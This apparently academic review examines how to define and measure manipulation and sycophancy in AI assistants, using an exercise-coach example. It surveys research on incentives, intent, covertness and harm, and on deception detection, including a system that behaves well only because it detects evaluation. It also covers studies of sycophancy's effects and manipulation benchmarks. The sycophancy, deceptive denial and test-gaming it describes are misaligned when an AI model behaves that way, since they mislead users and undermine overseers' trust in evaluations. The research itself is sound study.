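Carroll and colleagues are interested in systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. They describe four axes along which possible definitions vary, rather than offering a single definition: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They also review how one might test for each.

An incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour raises the reward, or lowers the loss, that the system receives in training. The usual tool for finding incentives is a causal influence diagram, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use to predict what a system's objective will encourage. The diagram contains the system's decision, relevant facts about the world, and the reward. An arrow means that one thing affects another. A simple diagram for the exercise coach would be:

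coach's reply → user's state → reward

Here the user's state is how confident they feel about their plan, and the reward depends on their rating and the time they spend. A fuller diagram would add a direct arrow from the reply to the reward, because users may like a clearly written answer whatever it does to their confidence.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control the user's state if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the user's state, to the reward. If there is no such path, the incentive can't exist. If there is one, whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers. One has to compare

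- the expected reward when the system follows its best policy, and
- the expected reward when everything else stays the same, but the user's state is what some other reply would have produced.

There is an incentive if these differ under every policy that earns the maximum reward. For example, suppose praise makes the user confident and a warning makes them worried. A confident user always gives a thumbs-up, worth 1 point, and a worried user never does. The best reply is praise, which earns 1 point. If the coach still gave praise but the user were in the worried state that a warning would have caused, the reward would fall to 0, so the coach has an incentive to control how the user feels.

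Suppose instead that a sports doctor scores each reply for accuracy without seeing how the user reacts. The reply still affects the user, but the user's state no longer affects the reward, which breaks the path and removes the incentive.

Everitt and colleagues say that the method can't compare the strength of different incentives, and that using it requires already knowing what causes what, although this often follows from how the developers designed the system. Carroll and colleagues add that it can be unclear what the parts of the diagram should be, because a person's beliefs and preferences don't separate neatly and a system may not represent the world in human categories. In 2023 they knew of no work that had applied these diagrams to language models.

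An incentive also doesn't prove that the system acts on it. The system may not learn the behaviour because training is too short, the data too limited or the model too weak, or it may learn a different strategy that works well enough. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a system with more than one good strategy. A recommender knows whether a user prefers comedy or drama, and it earns 1 point whenever the user watches what it suggests. The user watches anything that matches their preference or is addictive. The recommender can therefore earn the maximum reward by always suggesting what the user likes or by always suggesting addictive content. Someone who knew only the reward couldn't tell which strategy it had learned.

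The exercise coach could be in the same position if users rated praise and tactful warnings equally highly. Finding a path in the diagram gives an assessor a reason to examine the coach's behaviour, but it doesn't replace that examination.

### Intent

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They don't mean that the system has a mind or that its designers are less responsible. Including intent in a definition of manipulation would help identify systems that reliably act on their incentives. Without it, the definition might include a system that produces a harmful reply once while trying out random actions in training.

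One test they review, from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, counts an action as intended, roughly, if the system performed it, could have done something else, and had no better option according to its own model of the world and goals. Ashton's test, inspired by criminal law, also requires the system to foresee the result. Both are difficult to apply to a language model because nobody can directly observe its model of the world or what it values.

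Ward and colleagues propose testing for intention by considering what a system would do if circumstances were different. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would serve it equally well, provided that the same outcome was certain to follow. Suppose Alice is watering her plants because she wants them to grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still start the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

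By this test, a coach that pursues only ratings and time intends to please the user and keep their attention. If a warning were guaranteed to please the user as much as praise, and to keep them talking as long, the coach would find the warning just as good. (The guarantee may have to cover both effects. Ward and colleagues refine the test for agents that act for several reasons, none of which is sufficient alone.) The coach doesn't intend the injury, because a guarantee that the injury would get worse after a warning wouldn't make the warning any more attractive. The injury is a side effect, like Alice's car. Some lawyers would disagree, since indirect intent also covers side effects that are almost certain.

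An assessor could test this by telling the coach that a particular user gives top ratings to frank warnings. If the coach starts to warn, this is some evidence that it was praising people to get ratings. If it keeps praising, the result is hard to interpret, because the coach may never have been aiming at ratings or may have learned a habit that it can't adjust. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioural test agrees with the agent's own reasons only on the assumption that the agent does as well as possible even when its environment changes, and adapts only to gain reward. Few assistants are likely to be so consistent. The diagram can't show whether the coach praises people to get ratings either, because the path required for possible intent is the same one that makes an incentive possible.

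### Covertness

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Asking people is the obvious test, but they may be wrong about how the system works, as even its designers can be, and asking whether an assistant influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Researchers could also measure how well people understand the system, for instance by having them predict what it will do. But complex systems are hard to understand, and experts who do understand one still have to explain it to the public.

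Carroll and colleagues nevertheless think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. This leaves out many cases, such as a customer who pays for another year because cancelling is tiresome. The customer may not meaningfully assent, but they still have an acceptable alternative, so they haven't been coerced by Carroll and colleagues' own account of coercion.

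The 2021 definition fits this customer's case better because it counts open pressure as manipulation. Alignment researchers, like philosophers, therefore disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues write that experts often use "manipulation" to mean influencing someone in pursuit of a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. The words "or understanding" make the condition easier to meet, since a user may know that the coach is encouraging them without understanding why.

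### Harm, and the problem of the baseline

Carroll and colleagues treat the three causes in the 2021 definition as kinds of harm. This reading is slightly odd, because Kenton and colleagues say the influence need not be to the person's detriment. The causes are closer to what El-Sayed and colleagues call process harm.

Carroll and colleagues assess harm in the ordinary sense with a test from Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. The test requires a baseline for what would have happened otherwise. The simplest baseline is the person before they used the system, but people change all the time, and many changes are good. A reader whose beliefs change because a news app showed them accurate news hasn't been harmed.

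In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use baselines for a related purpose, which is to train systems that have no incentive to control "delicate" parts of the world. These are parts, such as a person's political beliefs, where it's hard to say what one wants and deliberate influence can easily do damage. They reward the system as if the delicate part had developed without the system's influence, and they suggest three ways to estimate that development. These could give three different verdicts on the exercise coach.

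| Baseline | Comparison for the injured user | Possible verdict on the praise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | The user as they were before the conversation | Harmful if it made them any more confident in a risky plan |
| Typical change | How injured people's plans usually develop over a week | Nearly harmless if most of them lose patience and train anyway |
| Trusted policy | The user after talking to a coach that mentions the risk | Harmful if the warning would have persuaded them to rest |

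Farquhar and colleagues consider the trusted policy the most principled of the three, if one can simulate it well enough. It also seems the fairest comparison for an assistant that advises people, but someone has to decide which policy to trust. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about recommenders, since "without the recommender" could mean random posts, posts in order of date, a competitor's product or no platform at all. If people would have become more polarised without the system, it's also unclear why that should be the standard.

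A simulation by Farquhar and colleagues shows why this is also a practical difficulty. They modelled ten types of user and ten types of article, and assumed that users become more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive to change users' preferences slowed the drift without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. All three baselines worked about equally well. But the drift didn't stop, and even random recommendations caused some. So a system can change people without any incentive to do so, and an assessor who attributes all of a user's change to manipulation will overestimate the manipulation.

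Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues reply that a system that chooses maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe, and that users may even ask for such influence.

They find it more promising to ask people what influence they want, for example how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and perhaps to ask afterwards whether they approve of a change. An exercise coach could ask new users whether avoiding injury matters more to them than training every day. The assessor would then have a standard that the user chose. However, the company would have a financial reason to ignore inconvenient answers, and a user may approve of a change only because the coach talked them into it.

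### The return of intent

Several definitions from 2025 and 2026, mostly of deception, bring back intent or something close to it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues for this with a simple example. A program flips one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on insider information, and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. This looks deceptive, but the program has no tendency to mislead anybody.

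The 2021 definition of deception handles most versions of this example, because the user's response doesn't benefit a coin. But a program that trades could meet every condition by luck, if its silence leads the user to leave the profits alone and profit happens to be its reward. The definition requires that the response benefit the system, but not that the benefit be the reason for the system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues say they want to capture systematic behaviour that the objective encourages, so this looks like a gap in their wording rather than in their idea.

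Shkolnikov closes the gap by requiring intent, defining deceit as misrepresenting information the system knows, with the intent both to mislead someone and to achieve an objective, whether the system's own or someone else's. The proposed test, which is more modest than the definition, compares a case where a model made an illegal trade and can protect its gains by denying it with a case where it made no trade and gains nothing by falsely confessing. If the model favours the false statement mainly in the first case, this is evidence that the advantage of misleading people contributes to its preference.

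One can also close the gap without referring to intent. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a survey that follows the functional approach and cites Kenton and colleagues, describes three observable signs of strategic behaviour: the signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, it recurs in similar situations, and experiments show that it affects what the receiver believes and does. But the survey's formal definition still relies on a mental state. It requires the receiver's belief to conflict with the *system's* belief, so applying it requires finding out what the system believes.

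In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Berger argues that behavioural definitions both include simple cases that pose little danger and miss what is distinctive about strategic deception. Berger instead requires the deceiver to have something like a belief that a claim is false and something like a desire for the other party to believe it. These "generalised" beliefs and desires are any states that guide behaviour in the right way, and Berger thinks that even thermostats have very limited ones. That makes it less controversial to attribute them to language models, but it also makes a finding of "intent" in this sense a poor basis for assigning blame.

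Intent-like wording has also returned in definitions of manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues' framework did not require intention, but *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which builds on it, describes manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason.

The best reason for returning to intent is practical. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, worry about a future system that behaves well in tests because it has worked out that its developers are watching. Such a system might defeat any check that looks only at behaviour, so they want to detect the intent itself. They also use animal examples, but to separate kinds of deception that the 2021 definition groups together. A stick insect deceives predators with its body. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet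 because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. Smith and colleagues are concerned only with the poker player's kind of deception, and they admit that it's hard to tell from a learned habit like the dog's. One clue is whether the dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical.

They deliberately leave out flattering and overly validating chatbots. They accept that these can do real damage, but developers can measure such behaviour directly and probably reduce it with ordinary training, without knowing whether the model intends anything. The exercise coach is most likely such a case, closer to the dog than to the poker player. An assessor can therefore use the 2021 definition without settling what the coach intends, as long as they add the condition that the praise occurs because it is rewarded. Showing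 this takes the same evidence about training as the indifference account requires.

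## Deciding whether sycophancy counts as manipulation

Sycophancy is probably the hardest everyday behaviour to classify under these definitions, because people often want praise, whereas nobody wants a con artist to cheat them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of one model. One version affirmed their views, one was neutral and one challenged them. Afterwards, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the affirming version.

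A sycophantic reply can mislead someone without containing anything false, for example by praising the good parts of a plan and leaving out its flaws. An employee who flatters a boss usually wants something in return, but an assistant may not. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Without Understanding* that AI systems lack such aims, and that their sycophancy comes from training data, training objectives and design choices.

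A user can want praise without agreeing to give up an honest assessment. Someone who asks an AI exercise coach to cheer them on through the last ten minutes of a workout is asking for praise. But if they ask whether it's sensible to run on an injured knee, they will probably take the same praise to mean yes.

### What researchers mean by sycophancy

Du and colleagues distinguish three types of sycophancy. Informational sycophancy is going along with a false factual claim, for example that running repairs torn cartilage. Cognitive sycophancy is accepting a user's judgement without examining it, such as the view that their training plan is well designed. Affective sycophancy is validating feelings excessively or uncritically, such as a user's anger at the physiotherapist who told them to rest.

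Agreement with false claims is the easiest type to test. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, asked GPT-5.4-mini factual questions and then repeatedly pressed it to accept a different answer. With no special instructions, its accuracy under this pressure was 59.6%. Its accuracy was 81.9% when it was told to put accuracy before agreement, and 8.7% when it was told to be strongly sycophantic. A test like this would miss the exercise coach, which says nothing false.

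Defining sycophancy as uncritical agreement with judgements does cover the coach, but often there is no correct answer to compare the reply with. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used other people's opinions instead. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Eleven AI models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The forum's verdicts are opinions, but the researchers got similar results when they used paid raters' judgements instead. They call this behaviour social sycophancy, because the model affirms the user's actions or self-image. It can involve disagreeing with the user, as when someone says they did something wrong and the assistant tells them they did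 what was right for them.

Emotional validation is even harder to classify, since comforting people is often right. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates excitement, which people tend to view favourably, from obsequiousness, which they don't. It also warns that the qualities that make an assistant seem understanding may also make it sycophantic.

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies cases by whether the assistant affirms a user's position or the user as a person, and whether it does so explicitly or implicitly. *Sycophantic Praise* builds on this, pointing out that a model can praise a user without agreeing with them. For example, the coach could praise a user's discipline and still tell them not to run.

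*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* tries to cover all of these cases with one rule. It describes sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between social alignment (being polite, empathic and supportive) and epistemic integrity (staying grounded in evidence and correcting people when appropriate). A reply is sycophantic if

- the user has expressed or implied a belief, preference or view of themselves
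- the reply shifts towards it, and
- the shift makes the reply worse as a guide to the truth, for instance by leaving out a correction or a relevant alternative.

In one of the paper's examples, a student says their advisor is overreacting and the introduction to their paper is clear enough for a top conference. One reply mentions the introduction's strengths but suggests checking whether it explains the problem clearly. Another says the advisor is too cautious and the student needn't spend much time revising. Only the second reply is sycophantic, because it replaces uncertainty with unsupported confidence.

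Three people applied the rule to 48 examples. Their agreement on the final label was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, but only 0.46 on whether the user had given a cue. So the rule is usable but leaves a lot to judgement. One alternative the paper considers is defining sycophancy by factual error alone, which would be easier to check but would not count the coach as sycophantic. Another is to include everything that pleases users, whether or not it misleads them.

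Whether sycophancy counts as manipulation depends partly on which of these definitions is used. If sycophancy includes everything that pleases users, much of it is harmless and plainly isn't manipulation. If it includes only behavior that makes a reply a worse guide to the truth, it is already close to what El-Sayed and colleagues call manipulation, since a user who relies on such a reply is likely to make a worse decision. People who seem to disagree about whether sycophancy is manipulation may therefore only be defining "sycophancy" differently.

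### Three replies to an injured user

Suppose the user with the injured knee tells the coach that they plan to run every day this week. Here are three possible replies:

- **False reassurance.** The coach says that running can't make the knee worse, which is untrue.
- **Accurate encouragement.** The coach warmly praises the user's discipline, says that running could make the injury worse, and suggests exercises that spare the knee.
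- **Praise without the risk.** The coach praises the plan and doesn't mention the risk, although it would describe the risk correctly if the user asked.

In this example, the user trusts the coach and gives each reply a thumbs-up, and nobody at the company wanted the coach to mislead anyone.

| Account | False reassurance | Accurate encouragement | Praise without the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, because nobody intended it | No | No, because nobody intended it |
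| Bypassed reason | Only if winning undeserved trust counts as bypassing | No | Yes, if the praise stopped the user thinking about the knee |
| Indifference | Yes, if the coach says it because it pleases people | Yes for the praise, if it is there only because it scores well | Yes, if the praise is there because it scores well |
| 2021 alignment definition | Yes | No | Yes, if the user took silence to mean that the plan was safe |

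Under the hidden-influence account, none of the three replies counts as manipulation, because the account requires intention. Without that requirement, the false reassurance and the praise that omits the risk would probably both count. The user can't easily tell that the coach has said something untrue or left something out, and both replies take advantage of the user's trust or wish for approval. The praise itself may not be hidden, since Du and colleagues cite studies in which people responded warmly to a computer's flattery even when they recognized it was insincere. But the user can't see that a warning is missing. The accurate reply hides nothing that matters to the user's decision.

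After the false reassurance, the user may reason soundly from the coach's claim that running is safe and decide to run. The reply bypasses their reason only if winning undeserved trust for a claim counts as doing so. The praise that leaves out the risk bypasses the user's judgement if the pleasure of being praised stopped them from thinking about their knee, but not if they had already considered the risk and accepted it. The accurate reply lets the user weigh the warning.

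On Klenk's indifference account, whether a reply is manipulative depends more on its cause than on its content. If the coach reassures people because they rate reassurance highly, it is indifferent to whether they have any reason to feel reassured. The same reply would be an error rather than manipulation if the coach were repeating a mistake from a bad medical website. Even accurate encouragement is manipulative if the coach gives it only because people rate it highly, although Klenk's practical test would probably not identify it as such.

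Under the 2021 definition, the response that benefits the coach is the thumbs-up, not the run. If the user gives it because they falsely believe that running is safe, they are responding from a faulty mental state, so the reassurance is manipulative. The mistake from the medical website would also count, unless the assessor requires that the coach says it because training rewarded it. Praise that omits the risk is also manipulative if the user took the omission as a sign of safety, but not if they knew the risk and simply enjoyed the compliment. Accurate encouragement may also earn a thumbs-up, but not through any of the definition's three causes.

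### What sycophancy does to users

These verdicts depend partly on whether praise changes what people think and do. Cheng and colleagues fixed their main analyses in advance and ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a past conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to a non-sycophantic version. They were also about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

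The other two experiments, with 804 and 801 people, used written scenarios and found larger differences. Sycophantic replies raised people's sense of being in the right by 62% and 43%, and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 28% and 21%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

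People also said they were 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic model with similar questions, and their trust in it was 6% to 9% higher. These self-reports, collected after one interaction, are the evidence for "dependence" in the paper's title. They show a preference that could lead to dependence rather than dependence itself.

The comparison in these experiments also makes the results hard to interpret. In the live chats, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) told the non-sycophantic model to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, not from praise making them less so. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

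Ibrahim and colleagues did include a neutral version, which used a second step to remove validating language from the model's replies. In their main study, 1,364 people in the United States either talked to no AI or had twelve conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. The conversations covered topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which the researchers chose because uncritical support could be harmful.

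People in the sycophantic group became nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group's average satisfaction with their social life was 5.51, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had labelled the satisfaction measure as exploratory. People in the sycophantic group didn't spend less time with others.

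A separate experiment with 592 people suggests how this might begin. After one conversation with the sycophantic version, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (0.18 standard deviations), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). The assistant could have produced these changes without saying anything bad about their friends, so an assessor who searched the transcripts for false or hostile statements might find none.

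Another result from Ibrahim and colleagues strengthens the worry about Cheng and colleagues' comparison. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so both findings can be right. But together they suggest that the harm from one sycophantic conversation is smaller when compared with a neutral conversation than with a critical one.

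The results differ again when chatbot advice is compared with no advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. People first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one, or no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than those who had no chat. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, but it didn't leave people significantly further apart than no chat did.

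Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot's advice, though one-sided, contained enough new information to outweigh the flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, it made people slightly more accurate. This surprised most of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82.3% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart. The result may not carry over to personal advice, because most people have less pride at stake in an investment exercise than in a family quarrel.

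The exercise coach could likewise leave users better off than with no coach but worse off than with a frank trainer. It might teach them a lot about training but leave out the one fact that an injured user needs.

Some evidence suggests that sycophancy affects how people feel about an assistant more than it affects their opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face* by Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), most of the 616 participants talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism. Sycophancy wasn't detectably associated with changes of opinion, but people in sycophantic conversations felt better and thought the AI agreed with them more. The researchers didn't assign people to sycophantic and non-sycophantic conversations, and at least 87% of conversations in every condition were sycophantic, so the study is only weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect on opinions.

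Naveed and Fain did assign people to versions of an assistant at random, and found something similar. In their study of 200 people discussing policies such as a four-day working week, the version made no significant difference to how often people changed their minds. But people found the version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and it was more likely than the default version to reduce their confidence. Among 198 people who used the assistants for feedback on emails, the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between versions.

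Under the 2021 definition, an effect on feelings could be enough if it leads to good ratings, but the assessor would still have to trace those ratings to one of the three causes. More flattery doesn't always earn more approval. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, and Naveed and Fain's participants didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default.

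### How users notice and explain sycophancy

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how people talk about sycophancy on r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum. They collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from the second half of 2025 and read a selection closely. Some users had noticed stock phrases of praise at the start of replies. Others had tested the assistant by proposing a bad business idea, asking the same question with a different slant, or comparing its answer with another model's.

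Their explanations differed. Some blamed training on human ratings, and some thought the models had picked up people-pleasing from human writing. Many believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose to keep people using it. Others blamed users for revealing in their wording what they hoped to hear. These beliefs aren't evidence of the cause, but they affect whether people feel wronged. One user had been convinced that a project would succeed, then concluded that the flattery was intentional, felt foolish for having trusted it and gave up the project. This closely resembles the feeling of being played that Susser and colleagues started from.

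Some users who were isolated or dealing with trauma said that validation had helped them, for instance to recognize abuse. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 9% expressed serious concerns. These figures are rough because they come from keyword counts.

The study shows that sycophancy isn't always covert, but it can't show how often people miss it, because the researchers searched for posts by people who were already discussing it. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) still cites it for the claim that users are unlikely to notice. Cheng and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for that claim. In the preprint, participants called the sycophantic model objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. Participants also trusted a reply less when told it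 came from an AI rather than a person, but it had about the same effect on their judgement.

### Manipulation without a manipulator, or poor service

One can argue that sycophancy is manipulation even though nobody intends to manipulate. The coach's praise, like a human flatterer's, persists because it works on people, whether or not it is good advice. Du and colleagues think people may respond to both in much the same way. If manipulation is wrong because of what happens to the person's judgement, it shouldn't matter much that nobody planned it.

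This argument needs a limit, since a bakery may keep a cake on the menu only because customers enjoy it, without manipulating anyone. The difference is probably that customers don't take the cake as advice. An injured user treats the coach's praise as a judgement about their plan, and that judgement is unreliable in a way they can't see. On this view, a coach that users have knowingly set to "cheerleader" would be much less manipulative than one they rely on for an assessment, even if both said the same thing.

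The opposing view is that sycophancy is just error or poor service. Zhou, Littlejohn and Garrard (2026) reviewed 26 papers in *A Scoping Review of Sycophancy in Large Language Models* and found that researchers treat sycophancy more as an operational trade-off than as manipulation through flattery. A human trainer who forgets to mention a risk is careless, and calling them a manipulator would accuse them without helping the client. The same could be true of the coach.

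"Error" seems the wrong word for a pattern that favours what users want to hear. If the coach were just bad at judging injuries, it would sometimes tell healthy people to rest. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot gave significantly more arguments for the user's leaning than against it in 23 of 30 tasks, and significantly more against it in only one. This objection doesn't rule out "poor service", because a company can serve people badly in a consistent direction.

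If an assessor accepts that manipulation can happen without anyone intending it, showing that nobody meant to mislead users doesn't clear the AI coach. The assessor has to find out whether the coach's advice changes with what the user hopes to hear, and whether training rewards this. If both are true, the assessor can hold the company responsible for building the coach that way, or for leaving it unchanged once the company knew, without claiming that the software intended anything.

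An assessor who thinks of sycophancy as poor service needs different evidence. They would compare the reply with what a competent trainer would have said, which requires knowledge of knee injuries but not access to the company's training records. One dangerous omission is enough for a complaint, even if the user ignored the coach and rested. But because this approach judges advice one reply at a time, it could pass a coach whose answers were all medically sound but whose constant affirmation gradually made users less satisfied with the people around them.

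When the coach offers praise without mentioning the risk, poor service is easier to prove than manipulation. An assessor with a single transcript can report the missing warning straight away. Before calling it manipulation, they should check whether the coach also leaves out the risk when a user with the same injury wants permission to rest.

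## Measuring manipulation in an assistant

Researchers who test an assistant for manipulation usually measure one of two quantities. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, for example how often an AI exercise coach leaves out a warning. Efficacy is how far the model's influence changes what people believe or do, for example whether the coach's users train differently as a result. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, using propensity as a rough measure of process harm and efficacy as one of outcome harm.

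### Counting techniques or changed minds

Propensity is easier to measure than efficacy. An assessor needs only transcripts and a list of techniques, so a developer can measure propensity before releasing a model. Measuring efficacy requires people and a record of what they thought or did before and after interacting with the model.

The two can give opposite results. Suppose that 20 out of 100 injured users would train after reading a leaflet about their injury. Two versions of the coach each send one reply to 100 similar users.

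- The pushy version makes 30 users feel guilty about resting, and 6 of them train. It gives the other 70 plain advice, and 14 of them train.
- The flattering version makes 5 users feel guilty, and 1 of them trains. It praises the other 95 without mentioning the risk, and 38 of them train.

If the assessor counts guilt trips, the pushy version has a propensity of 30% and the flattering version 5%. But 20 of the pushy version's users train, the same number as with the leaflet, so its efficacy is zero. The flattering version gets 39 people to train, 19 more than the leaflet. The assessor's list leaves out flattery, which works on these users, and includes guilt, which doesn't.

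Real lists have gaps too. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, turning people against an out-group, casting doubt on the user's sources of information, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The list doesn't include flattery or leaving out a risk, so the exercise coach could score zero.

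Efficacy has a different weakness, because it also counts minds changed by good reasons. A physiotherapist who talks people into resting an injured knee would score highly. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason.

It also matters whether the test measures opinions or actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments that measured both. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work as showing that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to act. Someone testing the coach should therefore ask users what they did that week as well as what they think about training through an injury.

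### Simulated users or people

Tests with simulated users are inexpensive and harm no one. The simplest benchmarks don't even need a simulated user. DarkBench, for example, gives a model single prompts and checks its answers for manipulative design patterns such as sycophancy and tactics for keeping users.

In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) simulated whole conversations. They prepared 1,000 scenarios in which someone asks an assistant for help, for instance with a purchase or a career decision. GPT-4o played the user for four turns, and 13 models played the assistant. GPT-4o also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative strategies. Two of the strategies are kinds of sycophancy, so this test might well flag the exercise coach.

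Four models averaged more than 30 points out of 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. All four were among the more capable models in the test, but so was GPT-5.4, which scored lower. Yue and colleagues suggest that training may be able to separate capability from manipulation.

They also scored how well the simulated user resisted, and found a correlation of -0.89 between manipulation and resistance. This is weaker evidence that propensity predicts efficacy than it seems, because a language model played the person and the same judge presumably gave both scores. The correlation also comes from 65 averages, one for each model in each of five kinds of scenario, and averaging hides most of the variation between conversations.

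Results with real people look very different. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. The researchers applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, which produced nine scores. Eight had no significant relationship with how much people's beliefs changed. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

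Language models did better when they predicted each person's new belief directly, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. Their predictions were still off by an average of 14 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. An assessor could reasonably use simulated users to compare two versions of the coach or to find conversations worth reading, but not to estimate how many people it influences.

Studies with people are limited by ethics, since researchers should not, for example, encourage injured volunteers to run as a test of whether they will. Akbulut and colleagues used invented investment funds and food supplements to avoid causing real harm, so their results are probably a weaker guide to what happens when someone's savings or health are at stake.

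### The comparison

Efficacy is a difference between two groups, so it depends on what the comparison group does. In most of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared political persuasion with a chat about something non-political, so their figures measure the whole effect of a persuasive conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used ordinary campaign advertisements as the comparison. In experiments with 19,145 people, seven language models outperformed the advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. This comparison is more useful for judging whether AI will make politics more persuasive than it already is.

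Akbulut and colleagues gave their comparison group static cards that argued for one side. A small difference between the groups could therefore mean that the conversation had little effect, or that the cards were also persuasive.

For the exercise coach, the most useful comparison is probably a version that mentions the risk of injury and is otherwise the same.

### An instruction to manipulate, or only a goal

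Researchers can instruct a model to manipulate people, or give it only a goal and see which methods it chooses. Instructing it to manipulate shows what a malicious customer could do with the model. Giving it only a goal is closer to how a company might use it if the company wanted more sales and didn't much care how it got them.

Akbulut and colleagues tested a model with and without instructions to manipulate, giving it a covert goal in both conditions. In what they call explicit steering, they told the model to use particular manipulative cues. In non-explicit steering, they left out that instruction and told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A difference in results could therefore come from the ban on deception as well as from the instruction to manipulate.

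Neither condition shows what a model does when nobody has given it a side to argue for. The company behind the exercise coach never told it to keep injured people training, so an assessor should test it with the instructions it has in the real product.

### The Gemini 3 Pro studies

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. The 10,101 participants came from crowd-working platforms. About a third talked to the model under explicit steering and a third under non-explicit steering, each for at least five exchanges. The rest read cards instead of talking to the model.

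Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies, they chose between two supplements.

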